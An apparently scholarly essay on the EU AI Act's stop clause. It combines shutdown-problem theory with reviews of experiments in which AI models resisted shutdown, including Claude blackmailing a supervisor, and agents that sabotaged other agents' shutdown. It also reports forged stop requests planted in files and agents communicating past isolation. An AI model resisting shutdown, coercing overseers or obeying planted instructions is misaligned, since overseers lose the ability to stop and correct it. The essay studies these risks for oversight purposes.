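- Obedience: the system shuts down whenever the human asks it to. In symbols, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that the model sets the request directly, so the condition also covers requests that the human would not normally make.
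- Vigilance: the human asks for a shutdown whenever carrying on is worth less than shutting down, given the information they have. In symbols, if E[U | information] < E[U₀ | information], then H = 0.
- Caution: shutting down does no harm on average. In symbols, E[U₀] ≥ 0.

Zero stands for a neutral result, which we can set at the value of never using the system.

Together, the three conditions ensure that the system's average value to the human is zero or more. Situations fall into two groups, based on what the human sees in them. In the first, carrying on is worth less than stopping, so a vigilant human asks for a shutdown, an obedient system stops, and the human gets the value of stopping. In the second, carrying on is worth at least as much as stopping. The overall average is therefore at least as high as if the system always stopped, and caution ensures that always stopping is worth zero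 or more.

Without the caution condition, the guarantee would be weak, because stopping the agent every time might be a disaster. Carey and Everitt added the condition to close a loophole. An agent could obey every order and keep its overseer well informed, yet avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If halting it would black out a city, a vigilant human might never tell it to stop.

Obedience concerns what happens after a request, whatever the agent wants. In the model, a stop can satisfy this condition whether the agent carries out the order itself or a human pulls the plug regardless of the agent's decision. Researchers can also check obedience without access to the agent's internals. However, an agent with a strong reason to resist could still meet all three conditions, as long as it cannot reach the plug and the human stays vigilant.

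Carey and Everitt's chatbot, trained to keep a person talking, illustrates why they require obedience as well as good results. A chatbot that never manipulates the person and always does as it is told has an expected value of 1/2 for the person. Another chatbot manipulates the person's requests and then does the opposite of what they ask, though it still works out what they want and shuts down whenever that is better for them. If the person's wishes change and they simply want the chatbot to obey, its value falls to −1, below the 0 from always shutting down. Carey and Everitt prove that a system must be obedient, and the human vigilant to begin with, for the system to stay at least as good as shutdown under every change of this kind that leaves the human vigilant.

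### A worked example

Suppose a system produces a result worth +5 in 90 percent of its runs and −100 in the other 10 percent. With no stop, the average is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5, so nobody should use it.

The next case adds a stop that always works and an overseer who catches 95 percent of the bad runs in time. Each halt means a loss of 2, for example in staff time. The average rises to 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × (0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 100) = 3.81. In each of the last three rows of the table, one assumption is changed for the worse.

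| Case | Stop works | Bad runs caught | Cost of a halt | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stop | – | – | – | −5.5 |
| Good stop, good overseer, cheap halt | 100% | 95% | 2 | +3.81 |
| Inattentive overseer | 100% | 40% | 2 | −1.58 |
| Harmful halt | 100% | 95% | 60 | −1.70 |
| Unreliable stop | 50% | 95% | 2 | −0.85 |

All three faulty arrangements are better than having no stop but worse than not using the system at all. A serious failure in any one condition is enough to cancel the benefit of using the system.

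The numbers in the table follow from one formula:

average = −5.5 + 0.1 × share of bad runs halted × (100 − cost of a halt)

When a halt costs 2, the overseer and the stop must together halt at least 56 percent of bad runs for the system to break even. When a halt costs more than 45, the system is not worth using even with a perfect overseer and a perfect stop.

False alarms matter much less here. Stopping a good run turns +5 into −2, a loss of 7. The overseer who catches 95 percent of bad runs could also halt about 60 percent of the good ones before the average fell to zero. Under Carey and Everitt's definition, a human can ask for more shutdowns than necessary and still be vigilant. A human who halts every run is always vigilant, but in this example would average −2, the value of a halted run.

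Even the arrangement that yields 3.81 does not strictly meet the three conditions. Caution requires halts to be worth at least zero, and here they are worth −2. The missed runs may also break the vigilance condition, which allows no exceptions. An overseer who ignored a warning on the screen was not vigilant, but one who missed runs that looked exactly like good ones may have been, because vigilance is defined by the information available. The three conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a non-negative average.

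How often a vigilant overseer has to interrupt also depends on information. An overseer who knows only that a run has started should halt it, because the average run is worth −5.5 and a halt loses only 2. With a reliable view of what the system is doing, the same overseer can let the good runs finish.

### The conditions beside Article 14(4)

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm in which the agent maximises its reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. It works by construction, but they point out that vigilance and caution both depend on what is good for the human, and that a designer who could write that down would have much less need for a stop. As partial substitutes, they suggest training agents to explain the consequences of their plans, having AI advisers debate a plan's merits, and favouring actions that are easy to reverse.

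The Act relies on people instead. Carey and Everitt do not discuss it, so the comparison in this table is not theirs.

| Condition | Nearest counterpart in Article 14(4) | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | Point (e): the overseer can intervene or interrupt | How reliably the stop must work, and whether it must reach subagents |
| Vigilance | Points (a) to (c): the overseer can understand and monitor the system, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output | Whether overseers actually notice trouble and act on it |
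| Caution | Point (e): the system halts in a safe state | What a safe state is |

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. Point (d), which lets the overseer disregard an output, works like a stop for a single decision.

The Act matches the proof's conditions most closely on obedience and least closely on vigilance. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand and monitor the system, whereas the proof requires them to request a halt whenever one is needed. Carey and Everitt also make the agent partly responsible for vigilance, because it can undermine its overseer's vigilance through deception or by withholding information. The Act treats automation bias as a weakness of the overseer, and point (b) does not mention systems that encourage it, for instance by writing reassuring progress reports.

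Responsibility is also harder to divide than the Act suggests. Carey and Everitt describe their combined property as joint, meaning that an agent has it only in relation to a particular human and interaction. Under the Act, the provider designs the system and the deployer chooses the overseer. A provider that has tested its stop with its own engineers therefore knows little about how a tired loan officer at a bank will use it.

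### How often overseers notice trouble

The evidence on vigilance is mostly discouraging. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven, including the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes that, according to the great majority of research, people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expect.

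Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) or to fail to act because the system gave no alert (errors of omission). Green reports that police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. People also wrongly override good advice. In several parts of the United States, judges often detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended for release. There are exceptions, such as the child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

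Most of this research concerns advice on individual cases, which is closer to point (d) than to stopping a running system. For a stop button, errors of omission matter more, and some experiments cannot detect them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found automation bias in fewer than 10 percent of cases, both at the US Military Academy and among the general public. But the experiment counted only people who switched from their own answer to wrong advice, so it could not measure how often people fail to act when nothing prompts them.

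Experience with other machines suggests that such failures are common even among professionals. Perez cites a 2017 study by the Flight Safety Foundation on unstable landing approaches. Pilots are supposed to break off such an approach and go around, but do so only about 3 percent of the time, even though they have the training, the authority and an obvious interest in their own safety. Most unstable approaches presumably end in a normal landing, which would teach pilots that carrying on works.

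An alarm may not help if the people who hear it misread it. One night in 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded in the control room of a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas. A toxic chemical was causing the pressure, but the staff blamed a familiar problem with condensed water. The chemical's release killed four workers. Point (c) of Article 14(4) should help to prevent this kind of misreading.

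The effort needed to stop a system also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. People would probably also be less likely to stop a faulty system if doing so required a form and a phone call to a manager.

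*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a recent laboratory study, comes closer to the work of overseeing a software agent. In the study, 36 people each worked on six Python programming tasks with the help of a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks, visibly failed an automatic check in another third, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in the rest. The participants knew that the check covered only basic functions, yet they fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects, about 39 percent. In 79 percent of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

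A visible failure seems to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the hidden defects and beginners 17 percent, though these groups were also small. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference.

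In the worked example, an overseer who caught 39 percent of bad runs would bring the average to about −1.6, while one who caught 57 percent, as the advanced programmers did, would just about break even. The comparison is rough because the participants reviewed finished code and did not have to stop anything. They also met a hidden defect in every third task, whereas an overseer may wait weeks for a fault. In earlier interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, some regular users of AI said that they checked less once a system had proved reliable, so rarer faults could well lower catch rates.

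Sterz and colleagues are more hopeful and call the evidence mixed. They say effective oversight requires four things of the overseer: the power to change the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to reduce risk. The first corresponds roughly to obedience, and a lack of any of the other three can undermine vigilance. For example, someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles may understand them perfectly and want to prevent accidents, but the job may be so dull that no normal person could stay focused on it. Shorter shifts might solve that problem, but training will not.

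Better design can also reduce what the overseer has to notice. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the machine produces a set of possible answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set contains only one answer, the machine goes ahead. Otherwise, a human chooses from the set. On some tasks this makes the joint decisions more accurate. The method could suit a credit-scoring model, which has no stake in whether anyone checks its work. It is less suitable for an agent with a reason to avoid interruption, because the agent's own output would determine when a human is consulted.

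Harmful systems can keep running for reasons other than inattention. Perez had two language models classify reports of AI incidents and found no stop in about 80 percent of the 1,213 cases retained. Where someone could in principle have stopped the system, they lacked either the legal authority or the technical means (mostly the technical means for agentic systems), so perfect vigilance would not have helped.

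### What a safe state is

Engineers have long distinguished between ways of stopping a machine. *Stop Categories*, part of the robot maker Universal Robots' documentation, lists three from the industrial standard IEC 60204-1. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the robot to rest in a controlled way and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings it to rest but leaves the power on.

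According to *Safety of machinery*, iTeh Standards' summary of the emergency-stop standard ISO 13850, a risk assessment determines whether an emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1. After a stop, the machine must stay halted until someone resets it by hand where the stop was triggered. The reset may permit a restart but must not cause one.

In some installations, cutting the power immediately is the most dangerous option. Perez gives the example of a chemical plant, where the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. If an operator simply cuts the power, the material may react out of control or escape. Engineers therefore decide in advance what the safe state is and in what order to shut things down. Sensors start an automatic shutdown when a measurement crosses a threshold. Many plants also move towards the safe state by default if the power or a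 signal fails, so they can reach it without a working controller.

A safe state also has to last, so a machine that has stopped is not necessarily in one. In July 2013 a crew member parked a train carrying crude oil on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic, with too few hand brakes to hold it. The air brakes made up the difference as long as a locomotive was running. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure slowly leaked away, and the train, which had been standing still for hours, rolled into the town, where fire and explosions killed 47 people.

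Revoking a software agent's passwords at once is the equivalent of a category 0 stop. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database, copying 500 at a time and then deleting them from the old one. If the overseer cuts it off between copying and deleting, up to 500 records will be in both databases, and staff may then update one copy and not the other. If the agent deletes each batch before saving the copies, a cutoff between those steps may cause some records to be lost from both.

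Databases offer a partial remedy called a transaction, a group of changes that take effect all together or not at all. If the connection breaks, the database undoes the unfinished group. A provider can therefore make an immediate cut fairly safe for changes within one database, whether or not the agent cooperates. An ordinary transaction does not extend to a second database, so the provider would also need a log outside the agent that lets somebody else finish or reverse the move. A transaction also cannot recall an email that the agent has already sent to a customer. Perez notes that a halted agent may leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions to other systems that somebody has to close, and that many agents in use cannot undo their actions.

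A category 1 stop would give the agent a short time to finish its batch before separate software revoked its passwords. The agent's cooperation would make the result tidier, but the halt would not depend on it. However, the agent can do more harm while it winds down. In the worked example, suppose an immediate cut causes a loss of 60, and a one-minute delay reduces the loss to 2 but lets a fifth of the bad runs that the overseer catches do their full damage. The share of bad runs halted in time drops from 95 to 76 percent, yet the average improves from −1.70 to about +1.95. If the harm happens within seconds, as with a bank transfer, the immediate cut may be better. A provider could reduce the danger of a delay by limiting the agent during that minute to the changes needed to complete the batch.

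Alignment theory offers little help in defining a safe state. Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers already have a utility function describing safe shutdown, an assumption they call unrealistic. They ask what an agent should do if it is ordered to shut down halfway through constructing a building. If it drops control of all its heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down everything it has started, parts of it must keep running for hours or days. If it is told to dispose of dangerous materials first, it could follow the wording in a way nobody intended.

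Carey and Everitt's proof has the same gap, because it assumes we already know what counts as S = 0. They write that the agent would ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly hand control back to the user. Nobody has yet turned that into a precise definition for an agent that runs an electricity network or has passed its work to other agents. Defining a stop is much easier for a narrow use such as credit scoring. A technical standard could require that, after a halt, the model issues no more scores, unfinished applications go to staff, and every firm that received a suspect score is told.

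## How current AI models respond to being told to stop

In the best-known experiment on shutdown, Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave thirteen AI models a list of maths problems and had them run a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a notice warned each model that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, who reviews the study, the three most capable models (o3 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, and Grok 4 from xAI) resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

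A line in the user's message telling the model to comply reduced the rate of resistance to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When the researchers added that the model should allow the shutdown even if it interfered with its work, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs. Its rate fell to 2 percent only when they gave the instruction priority over all others.

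The position of the instruction also mattered. Developers give a model standing instructions in a system prompt, which is supposed to have more authority than a user's message. Yet News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* reports that Grok 4 resisted in 97 percent of runs when the system prompt included an instruction to comply, and in 92.6 percent with no such instruction. This is awkward for a provider, who would naturally put a rule about stopping in the system prompt.

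Thorstad accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations. He has four reservations about inferring that future systems would resist even when their actions were leading to an existential catastrophe:

- Nothing the models did in the experiment could have caused significant harm.
- It was a single study of a single task.
- The resistance that survived clear instructions came largely from Grok 4, a model that already had a poor reputation for safety.
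- A later study removed the resistance by making the instructions clearer still.

### Clearer instructions

In the later study, *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times with each set of instructions. Their measure was stricter than Palisade's, because they counted the model as complying only if it went straight on to the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. If it explored the environment first and then complied, they counted the run as a failure.

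| Version of the experiment | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing it comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, with no failures in 500 runs each. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work everywhere. Palisade's own clarified instructions worked less well in their environment. A safeguard that depends this much on wording is fragile, since every deployer will write its own instructions.

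It isn't certain which change to the instructions helped. The successful version told the model that shutdown had priority. It also told the model to keep asking for the next problem, because Gemini had sometimes done nothing, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda emphasize the priority given to shutdown, while Thorstad emphasizes that the models now knew how to shut down.

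Rajamanoharan and Nanda also read the model's reasoning. When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it always wrote that it had to finish the task or at least save its progress. In 89 percent of these runs, it also wrote that the shutdown notice might be part of the puzzle. They conclude that the environment mostly reveals a risk of accidents from ambiguous instructions. They don't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, but think this environment is too noisy to measure one.

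### Stop requests in the middle of programming work

Biyani and colleagues inserted stop requests into recordings of programming work, which reduced the dependence on one artificial puzzle. The recordings came from two collections of test tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a set of sessions in which developers worked with a coding agent. They took 50 tasks or sessions from each source, inserted each of six requests at ten points, and gave the edited recordings to seven models, for a total of 63,000 tests. Some requests only told the model to stop. Others mentioned an emergency halt by a human overseer, a production failure, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task or a nearly exhausted budget.

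A response counted as non-compliant if the model postponed the shutdown, refused it or kept issuing commands for its task. The overall rate of non-compliance was 0.8 percent on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat.

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
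| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

These rates are far lower than those in the maths experiment, which supports Thorstad's caution about relying on a single task. The results give less support to his point about a single model, because Grok 4.6, a later version of the model that resisted most in Palisade's study, was among the most compliant here. Three other models produced nearly all of the non-compliance.

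However, the rates understate how often a cooperative stop would fail. Biyani and colleagues separately count replies in which a model neither stopped nor did any work, for example because the reply was empty or malformed. Such a reply may leave an agent running, just as a refusal does. If we include these replies, almost 10 percent of the requests on Terminal-Bench did not lead to a stop, and for Qwen and DeepSeek over 25 percent did not.

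Models sometimes kept working even after a signature check had confirmed that the request to stop was genuine. On SWE-chat, 60.8 percent of non-compliant responses came after such a confirmation. This share is high mainly because the models asked for a check on almost three quarters of the requests. The reported figures imply that models failed to comply with about 1.1 percent of confirmed requests and 2.0 percent of the others. On Terminal-Bench, the corresponding rates are 0.9 and 6.0 percent. The models decided when to ask for a check, so the difference doesn't prove that checking makes them more compliant.

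Some of these refusals are probably mistakes. In 18.5 percent of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses that Biyani and colleagues could classify, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. This error accounts for much of Qwen's worst result on SWE-chat, an 18.2 percent rate of non-compliance with a plain request to stop.

The tests did not interrupt live agents. The researchers blocked any further task commands, and a model's decision to terminate did not switch anything off. The models may also have noticed that they were being tested. Two other models rated how much each transcript looked like a test, on a scale from 0 to 1. Transcripts from the two benchmarks scored about 0.95 and 0.98. Those from SWE-chat scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for a separate set of genuine conversations. But these ratings measure only how the transcripts looked to the two rating models, and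 the tested models may have seen them differently.

### Telling a genuine request from a forged one

A language model agent reads both its operator's orders and the files it works on as text, so anyone who can write to one of those files can try to stop it. Biyani and colleagues address this with digital signatures. The operator signs each request with a private key, and the agent's instructions contain a fingerprint of the matching public key. The agent can call a separate program to verify the signature and report the result.

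They also ran the six requests on the two benchmarks without any signatures, and planted forged requests, which the model was supposed to ignore, in files and database results that it read during Terminal-Bench tasks. Their published comparison overstates the effect of removing signatures, because they counted replies in which the model neither stopped nor did any work as non-compliant only in the runs without signatures. For both kinds of run, the table gives the share of genuine requests on Terminal-Bench that did not lead to a stop.

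| Model | No stop, signature check available | No stop, no signatures | Stopped by planted requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

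Six of the seven models stopped less often without signatures. DeepSeek was the exception, perhaps because the signature procedure gave it more ways to reply in the wrong format. Without signatures, the models that best obeyed genuine requests were also the easiest to stop with a planted one. Gemini obeyed 96 percent of the genuine requests and 81 percent of the planted ones. Qwen ignored every planted request but also nearly half of the genuine ones. With only 32 planted requests per model, the exact shares are uncertain, but the difference between Gemini and Qwen is too large to be chance.

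Wording cannot distinguish a genuine stop request from a forged one, because a forger can copy any phrase that works. The most effective unsigned request announced an emergency halt by a human overseer and failed only 3.1 percent of the time on Terminal-Bench. Biyani and colleagues used the same wording for the planted requests.

Signatures are a better basis for trust, although someone with a stolen key could still issue valid orders. Biyani and colleagues did not plant forged requests in the runs with signatures, so they did not measure how much protection the check gives. In their design, the agent decides whether to have a request checked and what to do about the result. GPT-5.6-Sol had only about 7 percent of the requests on Terminal-Bench checked, and it stopped almost every time. The program that verifies the signature could instead halt the agent directly, so that stopping would not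 depend on how the agent judges the order.

### Agents that protect other agents

Companies increasingly run several agents together, and one agent may be able to affect another's shutdown. In September 2026, Amelie Knecht and three colleagues published *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, a study of 17 models. According to Financial Express, agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3 percent of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4 percent of control runs.

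etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026) reports that the researchers asked agents only to explore their environment, so that, unlike the models with maths problems, they had no task that could compete with the shutdown. Agents interfered more often when the shutdown seemed more final and when more agents were involved. An explicit ban reduced interference but did not eliminate it. Interference was also less common when the agent to be shut down was a stranger or when the environment presented shutdowns as routine.

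The theory of agents that maximise the value of their work doesn't predict this, because an agent without a task loses no work when another agent stops. One possible explanation is that the models imitate human behaviour. After an earlier study of models protecting one another (covered in Kahn, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026), John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai told Axios that he would expect such protectiveness from models trained on human data (*When AI agents help each other instead of following orders*, 2026). Another researcher, Peter Wallich, thought it more accurate to say that models "are just doing weird things". Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* (2026) describes the language of the agents in Knecht's study as emotional. That would fit imitation, but a model can produce emotional language for many reasons.

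The 38.3 percent figure probably doesn't apply to agents doing ordinary work. The interference almost disappeared when the researchers gave the agents a task unrelated to the shutdown, according to etailment. It rose again when the task itself triggered the shutdown. A company that assigns one agent to supervise and stop others would create something close to that second situation.

### Do the models have an incentive to resist?

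The maths experiments fit the theory's prediction that an agent resists shutdown in order to finish its work. Gemini complied every time when the shutdown came after its task, since there was no work left to interrupt. In the programming tests, models complied most often when they were told that the task had been cancelled and that nobody would use their changes. This result also fits the prediction, but the six requests differed in too many ways to isolate the cause.

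Biyani and colleagues used another AI model to classify the models' stated reasons for not stopping. In roughly a quarter to a third of the classified responses, depending on the source of the recordings, the stated reason was that the task came first or was nearly finished. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3 percent near the start of the recordings to 1.2 percent near the end, and claims of being nearly finished also became more common. An agent that gets most of the value only when it completes the job has the most to gain from a little more time near the end. But a stated reason may not be the real one, and about half of the non-compliant SWE-bench responses included no reason.

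Models also refuse to stop because the request looks suspicious, which has little to do with the value of the task. This was the most common stated reason on Terminal-Bench, at 38.6 percent. Most of these cases came from Qwen, whose non-compliance fell from 21.6 percent early in the recordings to 2.9 percent late in them, largely because it raised fewer such doubts. A model that ignores an order it believes is forged may be trying to do what its operator wants.

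Models also sometimes fail to stop because they misread the request. In the Terminal-Bench tests without signatures, they failed to comply 31.1 percent of the time when a warning that the agent had used 95 percent of its budget was followed by an order to terminate. This was the highest failure rate for any request. Kimi responded to one such warning by writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In a smaller test, 19 models received a plain request to stop on SWE-bench without signatures. Seven complied every time, while the worst, Qwen 3.5 9B, failed to comply 78 percent of the time. Qwen 3.5 9B is a small model, which suggests that resistance does not come mainly from clever planning.

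Researchers disagree more sharply about self-preservation. In the discussion under the post by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, one of the two distinguishes between narrow instrumental convergence, where a model resists being stopped because that would prevent the specific task it was given, and a general kind, where training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever its task. He thinks the maths experiments show only the narrow kind. A critic replies that the theory only ever needed the narrow kind, because much the same danger arises if a model works out anew in every session that staying on would help.

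The critic is right that, in theory, an agent can resist shutdown without wanting to survive. Evidence against a survival drive therefore does not count against the premise that agents can have an incentive to resist. The critic and the DeepMind author still disagree about how easily people can override that incentive. The DeepMind author expects that clearly stated priorities in the instructions will usually be enough if developers can control a model's goals in each session. The critic expects training on longer tasks to strengthen the reasoning that leads to resistance, and doubts that rules against one unwanted behaviour will prevent others. Results from current models mostly support the DeepMind author's view, since explicit instructions greatly reduced resistance in most of the tests, but Grok 4's response to its system prompt is a reason not to rely on such instructions.

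Most of these tests show only what a model does once it has learned of a shutdown. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that theirs would miss an agent that kept its operator from ever asking for a stop. They also tested only goals given to the models in their instructions, and a model might resist more when pursuing a goal it acquired in training.

An experiment that Anthropic published in 2025 did give models a chance to prevent a shutdown. Thorstad writes that Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. News Ghana reports that Claude Opus 4 made such threats about 84 percent of the time. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of the DeepMind post, Anthropic found that most of the models it tested still made threats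 when they had no explicit goal and when their replacement would have the same priorities. A conflict over an assigned task cannot explain these threats. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the situation.

Anthropic wrote its few scenarios by hand. To cover a wider range of realistic situations where nobody asks for anything harmful, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) generated scenarios automatically for *The Shadow Self* and tested 21 agents on them. Harmful choices of various kinds were common across models, but their frequency depended strongly on the agent's role and on whether the scenario presented the situation as real. The high rate in Anthropic's test may likewise be due as much to the story in the emails as to any settled tendency of the model.

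## Does the legal requirement address the incentive problem or presuppose a solution?

Current AI models usually stop when someone clearly tells them to, but not always. Article 14(4)(e) contains no instructions for a provider whose system sometimes carries on. One could therefore argue that the clause takes for granted what alignment researchers are still trying to achieve. The argument has four premises:

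1. The clause requires that overseers be able to interrupt the system.
2. Overseers are able to interrupt it only if pressing the button would halt it when they need it to halt.
3. A system with both the means and a reason to interfere may defeat the press, or may keep anyone from pressing.
4. The clause does not mention the system's reasons.

The conclusion is that compliance assumes that the system lacks either the means or a reason to interfere.

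A law can assume a solution by depending on one or by taking one for granted. A law that requires a bridge to carry 40-tonne lorries depends on strong steel but doesn't take it for granted, because an engineer who can't get any may not open the bridge. Article 14 might likewise make the provider responsible for removing the system's means of interfering with the stop button or its reason to do so. It would then address the incentive problem without solving it. The clause presupposes a solution in the second, objectionable sense only if a provider can comply without finding out whether its system would interfere.

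Soares and colleagues wrote in 2015 that people could correct the AI systems of the day by simply stopping and modifying them. Perez argues that the law on stopping machines has always relied on a division between people, who may evade a rule strategically, and machines, which are inert. Volkswagen's managers and engineers, for example, were responsible for the scheme to cheat in diesel emissions tests, and American courts sent two people to prison. A capable agent doesn't fit this division because it is a machine that may evade a rule strategically.

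### A working stop or only a button

Few people would dispute premise 1, though the clause complicates it by letting overseers "intervene" or interrupt. Premise 2 is more controversial because the clause can be read in two ways. On the device reading, the provider must supply a suitable control, just as a landlord must supply a fire extinguisher but need not guarantee that it will put out every fire. The outcome reading requires the provider to make sure that the overseer can in fact halt the system.

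Several phrases in the European Commission's consolidated text favour the device reading. Overseers must be enabled only "as appropriate and proportionate", and oversight as a whole need only "aim" to prevent or minimise risks. The drafters used the stricter word "ensure" in the fifth paragraph of Article 14, but not in the stop clause. Under that paragraph, oversight measures for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features must "ensure" that the deployer takes no action on a match until two people have separately confirmed it.

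The outcome reading relies mainly on the first paragraph, which requires effective oversight while the system is in use. A button that worked at the factory but fails after an agent edits the stop script does not meet that requirement. The stop procedure must also be one that "allows the system to come to a halt". Recital 73 uses "guarantee" for constraints that the system cannot override, though only "where appropriate".

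The outcome reading seems better suited to agents. Autonomy is one of the factors that decide what is proportionate, so the qualification makes the duty stricter for an agent's provider. A proportionate stop might take a minute or fail very occasionally, but it is hard to see how a stop that the system can resist could be proportionate. No court has had to choose between the readings, because the duty does not apply until December 2027. A technical standard that accepted any labelled stop control would settle the question in practice for many providers.

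Even on the device reading, Article 82 could apply if the stop were defeated. It covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk. A market surveillance authority that finds such a system must require the operator to take all appropriate measures to remove the risk. The drafters therefore accepted that compliance might not be enough. But somebody has to discover the problem first, and Perez points out that Article 82 does not refer to the stop capability or let the authority use it.

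### Who has the means to interfere

Most high-risk systems have neither the means nor an incentive to interfere, so premise 3 does not apply to them. The bank's credit-scoring model has no access to its own switch, and the same is probably true of most systems that sort job applications or score exams.

For agents, the strongest objection to premise 3 is Perez's distinction between a model, which only produces output, and the program that executes that output. Output that resists a shutdown has no effect until a program executes it, and a program that does so is working as its developers intended. Whether anyone can halt the whole system therefore depends on what the model produces, what the program is permitted to do, and who controls those permissions.

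Suppose the bank's agent is gathering an applicant's records when a stop order arrives, and the model responds with a command to delete the stop script. The command succeeds if the program can write to the folder containing the script, but fails with an error if the provider keeps the script in a folder the program can only read. The model and its output are the same in both cases, so a provider can remove this means of resistance without knowing why the model produced the command, or whether it had anything like a reason.

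This makes the clause much easier to comply with than the theory of the shutdown problem might suggest. However, it works only if the permissions are right everywhere. Perez uses "the program" as shorthand for several pieces of software, including the one that drives the model, the connectors through which it calls tools, and the services at the other end. Restrictions can fail, as they did in the July 2026 breakout at OpenAI. The company had meant to isolate some 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages through a shared store of software components, which they were supposed to read but not modify. OpenAI was running the test with reduced safeguards, so a careful provider might do better, but the designers thought they had closed the channel that the agents used.

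A stop mechanism that runs on software can itself be attacked. In 2017, investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. Its makers had built it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state in an emergency. People wrote Triton, but an agent good at finding software flaws might be able to attack a stop mechanism in a similar way.

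Removing the means to resist shutdown also makes an agent less useful. Thornley thinks it would be difficult to ensure that agents never have these means, and that doing so would give up the large benefits of equipping them with text channels, web browsers and even robot limbs. He therefore works on their motives. The agent that gathers records for a bank has to open files and send messages, so the provider can't simply take away its permission to do so.

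Thorstad doubts the other half of the premise. He thinks arguments that agents will have a reason to resist rely on undefended assumptions about how little the agents will care about human preferences. The scenarios that Chen and colleagues generated give his caution some support, since the misalignment rate was 15.8 percent for resisting shutdown and 26 percent for minimising effort. But premise 3 is only that a system with the means and a reason *may* interfere. That is enough for a legal duty about foreseeable risks, and a provider relying on Thorstad's point would have to show that its own agent cares enough about human preferences to stop.

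### What the clause leaves unsaid

Premise 4 is plainly true, since the stop clause does not mention reasons, goals or resistance. But an outcome rule doesn't have to list every cause of failure. The clause doesn't mention broken cables either, yet a provider whose button fails because of a broken cable has not enabled anyone to interrupt the system. On the outcome reading, a system's resistance is another cause of failure, which the provider must prevent by whatever method works.

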